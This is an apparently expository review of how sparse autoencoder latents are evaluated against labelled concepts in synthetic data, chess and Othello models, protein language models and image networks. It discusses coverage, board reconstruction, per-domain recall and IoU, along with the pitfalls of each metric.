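Logistic regression probes give an estimate of the F1 achievable from the same activations. On the 4,096 most common features, they reached a mean precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE score is about 0.88. Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because each probe used the best of 499 cutoffs on validation data while every latent used a cutoff of zero. The probes also covered a fixed set of common features, whereas each latent was scored on the feature closest to its direction. The remaining gap may be fairly small for the Matryoshka SAE. The standard SAE scored 0.58, and the difference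 in cutoffs is unlikely to explain most of its gap.

A high F1 doesn't guarantee that the latent's direction is right. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post by the benchmark's developers, the AI model Claude modified SAEs in a loop to improve their scores on *SynthSAEBench*. A comment on the post notes that the F1 scores are impressive but the mean cosine stays well below 1, so latents can evidently be on at the right times and still add the wrong vector to the reconstruction. One likely reason is that an SAE with too few latents gains by blending correlated features into one direction. This matters for adding or removing a feature, though it may not matter for detecting one. The developers had not yet checked whether the improvements carry over to SAEs for language models.

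### Properties of a chess or Othello board

Synthetic features are linear directions by construction, and nobody knows how closely the features in real models match this. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the coverage score, wanted exact labels for a network that had learned its own representation. Their two models have the same architecture, with eight layers and 512 dimensions, and were trained only on lists of moves. The Othello model was trained on 20 million random legal games and the chess model on 16 million human games. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard to do without tracking the pieces.

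A board state property is any function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. Piece positions in chess give 768 of these properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128, because its discs come in two colours. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues added strategic properties. Twelve apply to the board as a whole, such as whether there is a pin or whether the player to move could give check. The others are defined for each square, and cover whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player can legally move there.

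Even exact labels have to describe the board in the terms the model uses. Both models represent pieces as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than by colour. One chess latent is active for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and for a knight on e7 when White is to move. In both cases, the knight belongs to the opponent and is one square from its own back rank. If this latent were tested against "knight on e7" at every turn, each activation for a knight on e2 would count as a false positive. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by recording activations only immediately before White's moves.

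They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations from the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents. Coverage for a set G of properties is

Cov = (1 / |G|) Σ_g max_t max_i F1(latent i at cutoff t, property g)

where t is the relative cutoff, swept from 0 to 0.9. Since the best t was usually no higher than 0.2, a latent that tracks a board property tends to be informative even at a small fraction of its maximum.

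The formula and the text disagree about how often the choice of t takes place. In the formula, the maximum over t stands inside the sum, so each property gets its own cutoff. But Karvonen and colleagues write that they sweep t because coverage depends on it, and then take the best coverage score, which suggests a single t for the whole SAE. The difference can matter. Suppose an SAE has these best F1 scores on two properties:

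| t | Property A | Property B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Coverage is 0.60 with one t for the whole SAE and 0.75 with a separate t for each property. Choosing t separately can never lower the score, and it gives the search ten times as many chances to score well by luck. The real difference is probably smaller than in this example because the best values of t lie close together. Still, anyone comparing a new SAE with the published scores needs to know which rule produced them, and the paper doesn't specify it.

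### Coverage of 0.48 and reconstruction of 0.85

Coverage measures how well a single latent can stand for a property. Board reconstruction, the other score that Karvonen and colleagues propose, measures how well the position can be recovered from all the latents together. On one set of games, they list for each latent every property that it indicates with a precision of at least 0.95, regardless of its recall. On another set, they predict that a property is present if any latent listed for it is on. They compute one F1 score per board, across all properties, and average the scores.

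The best scores for piece positions were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For chess, the SAE has low coverage but reconstructs most of the board. Both scores can be right because many chess latents respond to arrangements such as "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3", and so have high precision but low recall for each piece. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.48 corresponds to a recall of 0.32. Three such latents that are active in different positions would together find 95% of the knights, for an F1 of 0.97, but the coverage score for that property would still be only 0.48.

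Coverage also gives every property the same weight, however rarely it occurs, while reconstruction weights each property by how often it appears on a board. Suppose one common property accounts for 90% of the pieces on the test boards and nine rare ones share the rest. A dictionary that detects the common property perfectly and the others not at all has a coverage of 0.1, yet it finds 90% of the pieces.

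The size of the gap in practice is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give the best chess scores for piece positions as 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Reconstruction is clearly higher in both sets of figures, but if 0.67 is right, the SAE would be losing a good deal of the information that the probe can read.

Which score to use depends on whether the goal is to find a single latent for each concept or to check that the dictionary has kept the information in a readable form. These SAEs usually lack a single latent that means "knight on f3", but they do fairly well if a list of latents per concept is acceptable. Both scores also revealed differences between SAEs that the usual measures missed. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents looked no better than those with 4,096 on reconstruction error and sparsity, but they scored higher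 on coverage and board reconstruction. Some of the advantage in coverage may be due to chance, because a larger dictionary has more latents to search for a match.

### Three controls

The probes show whether a low score is the SAE's fault. For piece positions they reach 0.98, so the information is in the activations and the SAE has failed to give it single latents. For some strategic properties the probes do badly as well. Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs and probes on a model with the same architecture and random weights, which shows how much of a score needs no knowledge of chess:

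| Property | Probe | Coverage | Reconstruction | Coverage, random model | Reconstruction, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
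| Square is under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Player could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Forks and pins are the clearest case where a low score is weak evidence about the SAE's quality. The probes reach only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins, so the model either doesn't represent these properties or doesn't represent them linearly. In either case, we shouldn't expect any latent to match them well.

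Comparison with the random model changes how to interpret several high scores. Coverage for "player has a queen" is 0.96, but a model that has learned nothing gets 0.93. Queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on, so the length of the move list is enough to predict whether a player still has one. The en passant latent depends very little on such shortcuts. A perfect score for check is less impressive because chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, and the model can copy that information forward without working out the position.

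"Player could give check" shows a different weakness of coverage. On the random model, a probe trained with labels scores 0.19, while the best latent scores 0.52. The latent can hardly contain more information than the probe. The search has probably picked a latent that is on most of the time, which raises the score for a common property. If the player could give check in 35% of positions, a latent that was always on would score 0.52. The best latent on the trained model scores only 0.54, which is almost no evidence that it represents the property. The precision requirement in board reconstruction removes this effect, and the random model's score falls to 0.03. It doesn't remove the effect of move number, which predicts an early queen with high precision.

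Othello has higher raw coverage than chess (0.52 against 0.48), but chess is higher once the random model's score is subtracted (0.37 against 0.25).

Karvonen and colleagues also leave pieces on their starting squares out of the chess scores, because counting them would inflate the scores even with exact labels. Nearly every piece is on its original square at the start of a game, so a model that tracks only the number of moves played can predict most of the board. To show the effect, they trained an SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01, but rose to 0.52 when they counted the starting squares.

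All of these controls change the model or the properties, but not how the SAE is trained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a stricter comparison in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Training such an SAE on the real chess model would show how much of the 0.48 comes from learning the right directions.

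### Coverage for neurons

Coverage can also be computed without an SAE. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, apply both chess scores to the model's own neurons. They designed their model, MoE-X, so that its neurons would be readable without an SAE. It replaces a layer's single block of neurons with eight smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to two of them. Unlike an ordinary mixture of experts, MoE-X uses ReLU neurons and a router that favors experts in which few neurons will be active.

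| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model without experts | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture of experts with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU cut the average number of non-zero neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. Reconstruction rose by almost 0.1 while coverage stayed the same, so coverage alone would have shown no benefit from ReLU. This pattern would be expected if sparser neurons respond to narrower arrangements of pieces, which makes them more precise without improving their recall.

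The comparison between the ordinary model and the mixtures is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues matched the models by the number of parameters active per token, but the mixtures have 16,384 neurons in the layer and the ordinary model has 4,096, so the search for the best neuron has four times as many candidates in the mixtures. The same caution applies to their comparison with an SAE, where a model with a widened layer of 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, against 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 latents on a narrower model. The comparison among the three mixtures is fair in this respect because they all have the same number of neurons.

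### Recall against required precision

Board reconstruction fixes the required precision at 0.95, whereas *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies it and plots the resulting recall. The agent in this paper plays the Game of Hidden Rules, sorting coloured shapes into four buckets. It has to work out by trial and error which of two hidden rules assigns shapes to buckets, and its only feedback is whether the game accepts each move. The concepts are the shape and the bucket that the agent chose, so the game log supplies exact labels.

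With the cutoff at zero, they calculate each latent's precision for a concept and keep all latents whose precision is at least τ. Recall is then the share of decisions with the concept on which at least one of these latents is on:

Recall(c, τ) = P(some latent with precision ≥ τ is on | concept c is present)

As τ rises, fewer latents qualify, so recall can only stay level or fall. A curve that stays high up to a strict τ means that precise latents cover nearly all cases of the concept between them. Tan and colleagues summarise the curve by its average height for τ between 0.30 and 0.98. They also give the precision of the whole group, which counts as on when any member is on:

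| Concepts | Average recall over the curve | Recall at τ = 0.8 | Group precision at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The curve shows more than a single F1 score, because a reader can look up the recall at any required precision. But the horizontal axis gives the precision of individual latents, and the precision of the group can be much lower. Suppose ten latents are each active on 100 decisions, 80 of them correctly. If all ten are correctly active on the same 80 decisions and incorrectly active on different ones, the group has 80 true positives and 200 false positives, a precision of 0.29.

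The bucket concepts show that the curve can be misleading on its own. Their recall is perfect at every required precision, but the group precision at τ = 0.8 is only 0.513. Each decision involves exactly one of four buckets, so the average base rate is 0.25, and a group with perfect recall and that precision must be on for about half of all decisions. The averages in the table give a group F1 of roughly 0.68 for buckets and 0.75 for shapes, whereas the curve ranks buckets above shapes. Board reconstruction avoids this problem because its final F1 counts the false positives of the combined prediction.

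Two choices in the study's design probably raise recall. The definition sets no minimum number of activations, so a latent that is active for only three decisions is included in the group if it happens to be right each time. The SAE's training also included a term that rewarded predicting the agent's choice of action. Since the concepts are parts of that choice, the result doesn't show how well an SAE trained only on reconstruction would do.

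The individual latents Tan and colleagues describe resemble the ones from chess. One is on when the agent successfully puts a square into bucket 2. Another is on when the agent opens an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time. Such latents can be highly precise for "square" or "bucket 1", but each covers only a small part of the concept.

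## Tests against expert annotations of proteins

Biologists supply the labels for proteins, unlike chess labels, which all follow from the rules. A protein label exists only where someone has studied the protein and recorded the result, so a latent that detects a real binding site can be marked wrong because nobody has entered that site in the database.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, of twenty common types. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids, and its training data contain no structures or descriptions of function. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that the model's activations still carry information about structure because the sequence largely determines how a protein folds. Swiss-Prot is the manually curated part of UniProt, a public protein database.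 Its curators mark which positions in a chain form a binding site, a chemical bond, a short functional pattern (a motif) or a domain, which is a longer section that folds and often works as a unit.

### From database entries to labels

Simon and Zou studied ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model with six layers, each of which represents an amino acid with 320 numbers. They took 50,000 random Swiss-Prot proteins with fewer than 1,024 amino acids and turned each annotation into yes/no labels for individual amino acids. For example, if an entry lists a protein kinase domain at positions 40 to 290, each amino acid in that range gets a 1 for "protein kinase" and is marked as part of the same domain. They split the proteins evenly into a validation set and a held-out set.

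The study kept a concept if the validation set had more than 10 separate examples of it or more than 1,500 amino acids labelled with it, and 433 concepts passed. A concept could pass with only six domains of 300 amino acids each. F1 is very uncertain with so few examples, even if the labels are perfect.

For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings, each with 10,240 latents. They calculated each SAE's best F1 for each concept on a fifth of the validation set, using the 135 concepts with enough examples there, and kept the SAE with the highest average. They therefore used the labels to choose the SAE as well as the latent and the cutoff. For each latent-concept pair, they then kept the best of five cutoffs between 0 and 0.8 of the latent's maximum, and required an F1 above 0.5 on both halves.

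The held-out half protects against choices that scored well by chance, but probably less than one would expect from 25,000 proteins. The same protein often occurs in many species with nearly the same sequence. Simon and Zou describe a random sample split equally, but no step that keeps related proteins in the same half, so near-identical sequences can appear in both. A latent that responds to one family of such sequences could then pass on both halves without detecting the concept in more distant proteins.

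### Recall counted per domain

Ordinary recall was misleadingly low for some latents. One of them, f/7653, detects the tyrosine recombinase domain, which belongs to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was on at the same two conserved positions in all 45 of these domains in the held-out set and nowhere else, so its precision is 1. Its recall is only 0.011, because the domains average about 180 amino acids and the latent is off at all but two. F1 is therefore about 0.02, although the latent identifies every tyrosine recombinase in the set.

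Simon and Zou changed the recall and left the precision alone:

precision = amino acids with the latent on and the concept present / amino acids with the latent on

recall = domains with the latent on at least once / all domains

F1 is still the harmonic mean of the two. For f/7653 both are now 1, and so is F1.

The change removes the firing-rate ceiling, which prevented a latent that is on for 1% of a concept from ever matching it. Precision and recall also no longer come from one confusion table, so the formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and the conversion to the Jaccard index don't apply. A score of 0.8 under this rule can't be compared with 0.8 for a chess latent.

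A latent that is on at random also benefits. If it is on for a share q of all positions, it hits a domain of L amino acids with probability 1 − (1 − q)^L:

| Domain length | On for 0.1% of positions | On for 1% | On for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A latent that fires at random on 1% of amino acids will fire at least once in 95% of domains that are 300 amino acids long. High recall on long domains is therefore little evidence that a latent matches the concept, and the evidence has to come from precision. When recall is close to 1, an F1 above 0.5 requires a precision above one third.

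How hard it is to match an annotation depends on its base rate, the share of amino acids it covers. If a domain covers 0.1% of all amino acids, random activations have a precision of 0.001 and an F1 of about 0.002. To match, a latent must be on inside the domain more than 300 times as often as expected by chance. If an annotation covers a third of all amino acids, a latent that is on at random for a few percent of positions would have an F1 near 0.5. With ordinary recall, a random latent would have to be on nearly everywhere to score that high. So a reader needs the base rate to judge a match to a common annotation such as "disordered region", which marks stretches without a fixed shape.

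Counting precision by amino acid and recall by domain also lets one long domain dominate the score. Suppose there are 20 labelled domains, and a latent is on for 200 positions in one domain, one position in each of the other 19, and 100 positions outside the domains. Recall is 1, precision is 219 / 319, or 0.69, and F1 is 0.81. Without the long domain, precision would be 19 / 119 and F1 only 0.28. Requiring an F1 of 0.5 on both halves would usually exclude such a latent, because the long domain can be in only one half.

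The rule also favours high cutoffs. A domain counts as found if a single position exceeds the cutoff, so raising the cutoff removes false positives without losing any domains until it passes the highest activation in one of them. Goldberg and colleagues saw the same effect with passages of text.

The more basic problem is that fragments get full credit. A latent that is on throughout the tyrosine recombinase domain and one that is on at only two positions in it both score 1. Either can be used to find proteins that contain the domain, but only the first can be used to mark where the domain begins and ends, and F1 no longer distinguishes them. Reporting ordinary recall next to the per-domain figure would fix this with no downside.

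### Latents against neurons

In Simon and Zou's best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The latents covered 143 concepts and the neurons 15. These are probably totals for the whole model rather than for one layer, because the lists of matched concepts cover all six layers together and have about that many entries.

The 2,548 may count pairings of a latent with a concept, which is how Simon and Zou's methods section describes the tally. A latent that matches three concepts would then count three times. This would explain how Swiss-Prot concepts can label less than 20% of latents across layers, as Simon and Zou also write, even though 2,548 is about a quarter of the 10,240 latents.

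The latents' advantage over neurons is modest as a share of the available units, since 46 of a layer's 320 neurons is 14%. The difference in the number of concepts, 143 against 15, is more informative, but it is partly due to the search having 32 times as many latents as neurons to choose from. Simon and Zou also scaled each neuron from its minimum to its maximum and counted high values as on, so a neuron that signals a concept with a low value could not be matched to it.

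SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched no Swiss-Prot concepts, though hundreds of their latents matched single types of amino acid, so a large pool of candidates is not enough to produce matches. This result is clearer than the one from the random model in chess. Simon and Zou take the difference between latents and neurons as strong evidence that the model stores concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. An untrained SAE on the *trained* model, the control that Klotz and colleagues use for images, would test this more directly by showing how many of the 143 concepts can be matched merely by trying 10,240 random directions in activations that already contain the information.

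Latents that match the same concept often activate on different parts of the same domain. Simon and Zou examined three latents with similar directions that all respond to protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One activates on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, which carries out the reaction. The other two activate at different places near the loop. Per-domain recall allows all three to match "protein kinase", and a user could not tell from the label or the score that they detect different parts.

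The study also tests glycine, a concept with exact labels because the sequence itself shows which amino acids are glycine. Three latents match it with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Three others activate on glycines that recur at every third position, as they do in collagen. These would have low recall for "glycine" and appear far down a list of matches ranked by F1. But when Simon and Zou increased their activation at a single glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later, while increasing the latents with the best F1 affected only the position where it was done. The experiment used a few short sequences, but it shows how a search for the best match to a simple label can miss latents for a more specific pattern that the model uses.

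### What a required F1 of 0.5 lets through

Matches to the same concept can differ greatly, as three other latents show. All three match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. A beta barrel is a sheet of protein rolled into a tube, and many other proteins have one too.

The first latent, f/1503, has an F1 of 0.998 and is on almost exclusively in the receptors. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou report that these two have high recall and lower precision, because they respond to beta barrels in general. If their recall is 1, their precision follows from the F1:

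| Latent | F1 | Precision if recall is 1 | Share of activations outside the labelled barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| f/1503 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| Second latent | 0.793 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Third latent | 0.611 | 0.44 | 56% |

The third latent easily passes the required F1 of 0.5, even though more than half of its activations may fall outside the concept it is matched to. Its label is also too narrow. "Beta barrel" would describe the latent much better, but the search is limited to a list of concepts. If that list includes the receptor's barrel but not beta barrels in general, the latent gets the narrower label.

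A required F1 of 0.8 would have kept f/1503 and rejected the two general latents, but it would also have rejected good latents for concepts with incomplete labels. At 0.5, the two general latents do not affect the count of matched concepts, because f/1503 already matches the concept properly. The count of matching latents includes all three, so it is less trustworthy.

### False positives that are missing annotations

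When a latent has an F1 near 1 and a few activations outside the labels, those activations are worth checking. Latent f/939 activates on one conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions in a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found that all but one of the proteins with a high activation had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. In the remaining protein, the region around the activation closely resembled the labelled motifs. InterPro, a database that combines several collections of protein signatures, lists a Nudix motif for that protein.

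A similar case involves f/436, which responds to a stretch of about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which are found in many enzymes that cut other proteins. One protein with a high activation had no annotation for this domain in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro lists one. In both cases, the evaluation had counted a correct detection as an error.

InterPro confirms that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, but not that it is at the position where the latent is on. Many InterPro signatures are themselves sequence patterns, so their agreement with a model trained on sequences isn't the same as experimental confirmation. A third latent is on beside sugar-binding sites in certain bacterial enzymes. Simon and Zou use it to propose binding sites that aren't marked in any database, and they say these need further validation.

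They also write that false positives "often" turn out to be missing annotations, but they give examples, not a rate, and the examples come from latents that already matched their concepts well. A false positive from f/939 is a good candidate for a missing label because nearly all of that latent's other activations are correct. Most false positives from the third beta-barrel latent are probably other barrels.

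Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automate this kind of check in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. They match latents against more than 20 sources of annotation, then compare the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a latent is on. If an unlabelled protein has the same local structure as the labelled ones, the label is probably missing. They find at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that sorts protein domains by shape and ancestry. Structure is better evidence than a second set of sequence patterns, because a latent that merely responded to a common run of amino acids would often fail the comparison.

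Some of the sources that Silberg and colleagues use have hierarchical codes, which divide broad classes into narrower ones. This could help with the naming problem above, since a latent for beta barrels in general can be matched to the broad class instead of being named after one type of barrel.

Nobody knows the share of missing labels for most of these concepts, but the gaps in biological databases are large:

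- *CATHe* used a classifier to give CATH labels to 4.62 million domains that had none, keeping only predictions with an expected error rate below 0.5%.
- *Decoding functional proteome information in model organisms using protein language models* counted 1,012 proteins in baker's yeast and 9,158 in the worm *C. elegans* for which UniProt lacked at least one of three kinds of functional annotation.
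- According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, curators of the main database of short linear motifs had entered only about 350 by 2025, because finding one by experiment is slow.

None of these is an error rate for Swiss-Prot's position labels, which curators check by hand, but they do suggest that missing labels lower F1 more for some concepts than for others. A perfect latent falls below a required F1 of 0.5 only when more than two thirds of the labels are missing, which is unlikely for protein kinases but quite possible for a motif that few laboratories have studied. The SAE may therefore have captured some of the unmatched concepts well.

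Sometimes the database has no label for a latent's concept. One latent in Simon and Zou's study detects a kind of helix built from repeats of six amino acids. Swiss-Prot has no annotation for this helix, so F1 scores can't identify the concept. To describe such latents, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, which read data on proteins with different activations and wrote a description of each latent. It then used the description to predict that latent's highest activation in other proteins. Across a sample of about 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

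The accuracy of these descriptions was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11), so a low F1 against the database is poor evidence that a latent is uninterpretable. But the 0.72 is probably inflated. Simon and Zou chose test proteins from every level of activation, which makes high and low cases easier to tell apart than in a random sample, where most proteins wouldn't activate the latent at all. Claude also saw the Swiss-Prot information for the proteins it was judging.

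### The same test on a larger model

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same test, including per-domain recall, to models of two sizes from the ESM-2 family. One was the 8-million-parameter model and the other had 3 billion parameters. They trained a TopK and a Matryoshka SAE on each, always with 20,480 latents and 100 of them active per amino acid. The table gives the number of concepts with a best F1 above 0.5, for the main types and for the whole list:

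| Type of concept | Concepts tested | 3B, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK | 8M, Matryoshka | 8M, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions of interest | 55 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Motifs | 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All concepts | 476 | 233 (48.9%) | 233 (48.9%) | 72 (15.1%) | 95 (20.0%) |

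The larger model's best F1 was higher on about 400 of the 476 concepts, by 0.25 on average. Every SAE had the same number of latents, so a larger pool of candidates can't explain the difference. SAE design made little difference on the larger model, but TopK did somewhat better on the smaller one.

Nearly all of the gain comes from domains, which make up 123 of the 138 additional concepts that the larger model matched with TopK. The number of matched motifs rose only from three to five. Short annotations are harder to match under this scoring rule because a latent that activates on a motif and a few dozen amino acids around it has low precision for the motif but perfect precision for the surrounding domain. The headline figure of 48.9% therefore depends a good deal on the proportion of domains in the concept list, which here is more than half.

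The small model's result may reflect its SAEs as much as the model itself. A vector of 320 numbers is easy to describe with 100 active latents, so training puts little pressure on each latent to be selective. The larger model's vectors have eight times as many numbers but are also described with 100 active latents. Simon and Zou matched about a third of a similar list of concepts with the small model, compared with 15 to 20% here, although they could draw on all six layers. Parsan and colleagues compare only latents, so a concept without a match might be missing from the model or only from the SAE's dictionary. Probes would help to distinguish these cases, as they did in chess.

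### Labels for whole proteins

A different version of the test gives each protein a single label. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, used terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. They tested 15 terms on a 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 model. For each term, they took 5,000 proteins with the term and 5,000 unrelated ones, tried eight cutoffs between 0 and 0.8, and kept the best F1. Precision and recall are both calculated over whole proteins, so recall is the ordinary kind and the problem of long domains doesn't arise.

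Balanced test sets like this one make F1 scores look high. A latent with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 gets an F1 of 0.92 here, but would get only 0.26 if 1% of proteins carried the term. Liu and colleagues cite Simon and Zou for their method, but the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

ProtSAE, which is trained to match its latents to chosen concepts, had higher F1 scores than the three ordinary SAE designs in the comparison. It reserves one latent for each concept and uses labelled proteins to train that latent when to activate. Its training loss also includes terms for relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another. The evaluation excludes the training proteins, so memorization alone can't explain the scores. But a latent trained on labels is closer to a probe than to a latent an SAE discovered, and its F1 score can't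 show whether unsupervised training would have found the concept.

The same study has a comparison that is useful for ordinary SAEs. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict protein functions, once from the model's own activations and once from the latents of each SAE. They scored them with F_max, the best F-score that any one cutoff achieves when precision and recall are averages over proteins:

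| Input to the probe | F_max |
|---|---|
| Model activations | 0.537 |
| Standard SAE | 0.421 |
| Gated SAE | 0.441 |
| TopK SAE | 0.444 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 |

The three ordinary SAEs lost some of the information about function, even when a probe could combine all their latents. For these concepts, a low single-latent F1 is therefore partly due to information missing from the whole dictionary, which a better choice of latent or cutoff could not recover. ProtSAE's lead over the direct probe is less certain, because the probe has the larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.522, against 0.487 for ProtSAE).

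### Checks outside the databases

Laboratory measurements offer a test that doesn't depend on what curators have entered. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* aligned latents with annotations such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site", then examined mutations that change one amino acid. Proteins lost more function in experiments when a mutation pushed such a latent below its normal activation at more positions. The study had not used those experiments to choose the latents.

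This is good evidence that the latents carry information about function, but weaker evidence that their labels are correct, since a mutation that ruins a protein might lower the activations of many latents, whatever their labels. A more specific test would check whether mutations that turn off the "ATP binding site" latent reduce ATP binding in particular.

Many properties have no position labels to match latents against. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for latents related to how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some of the latents were active at amino acids already known to stabilise these proteins, and others at positions that nobody had linked to stability. Working out what each latent meant still depended heavily on experts examining it by hand.

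## Tests against human-labelled images

Bad labels are easier to find in image datasets than in protein databases, because anyone can check a photograph's label by looking at it. Researchers also used images when they first matched single units of a network to a long list of labelled concepts, years before SAEs came into use.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to measure how interpretable different image networks are. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit scans the image and produces a map with one activation for each position on a coarse grid. The labels came from Broden, a dataset they assembled from five existing ones. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and most of its labels mark individual pixels.

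For each unit, they found the activation that only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset exceed, and used it as the cutoff. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image labels and marked the pixels above the cutoff. They then compared the marked pixels with those labelled with each concept and calculated the IoU (the Jaccard index) over the whole dataset. A unit counted as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04. As an F1 score, that is

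F1 = 2 × 0.04 / 1.04 = 0.08

Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.04, but their cutoff makes high scores impossible for many concepts. A unit is on for 0.5% of pixels, whatever it detects. If a concept covers a larger share p of the pixels, IoU can't exceed 0.005 / p:

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
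| 2% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of pixels. No unit could have reached the required IoU of 0.1 for a colour that common. The coarse maps lower the scores further, because even a unit that detects every dog marks a blob around each one instead of its outline.

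Chance alone would give even lower scores. A unit that is on for a random 0.5% of pixels has an expected IoU of at most 0.005 for any concept, so the required level is at least eight times what chance would give. Bau and colleagues report that changing this level changes the number of detectors in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This stability is enough for comparing networks, but it doesn't show that the label fits a unit with an IoU of 0.05.

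Some units match better than that, but their F1 scores are still low. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show ten units from the network ResNet-152 with IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. These correspond to F1 scores between 0.16 and 0.45, so even the best of the ten would fail a required F1 of 0.5. However, these scores are calculated over every pixel, and a unit that outlines dogs badly might still be very good at identifying which images contain one.

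Two checks suggest that the labels are meaningful. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in one layer with random combinations of them, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So most matches depend on the units the network learned, though random combinations still matched about a fifth as many concepts. They also showed people the 15 image regions that activated each unit most strongly and asked whether the unit's label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

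The second check covers only the strongest activations, so it measures precision at a very high cutoff. It can also fail to settle which name is right. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, describes a unit that people called a window detector but the method matched to "chequered".

### What the weaker activations match

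A cutoff at the top 0.5% ignores almost all of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the best label in each. A label could be a single concept or a combination such as "sky or blue". They found that a unit's label changes with the range, and that moving the cutoff favours some types of concept over others. A network may therefore look interpretable in one activation range and uninterpretable in another.

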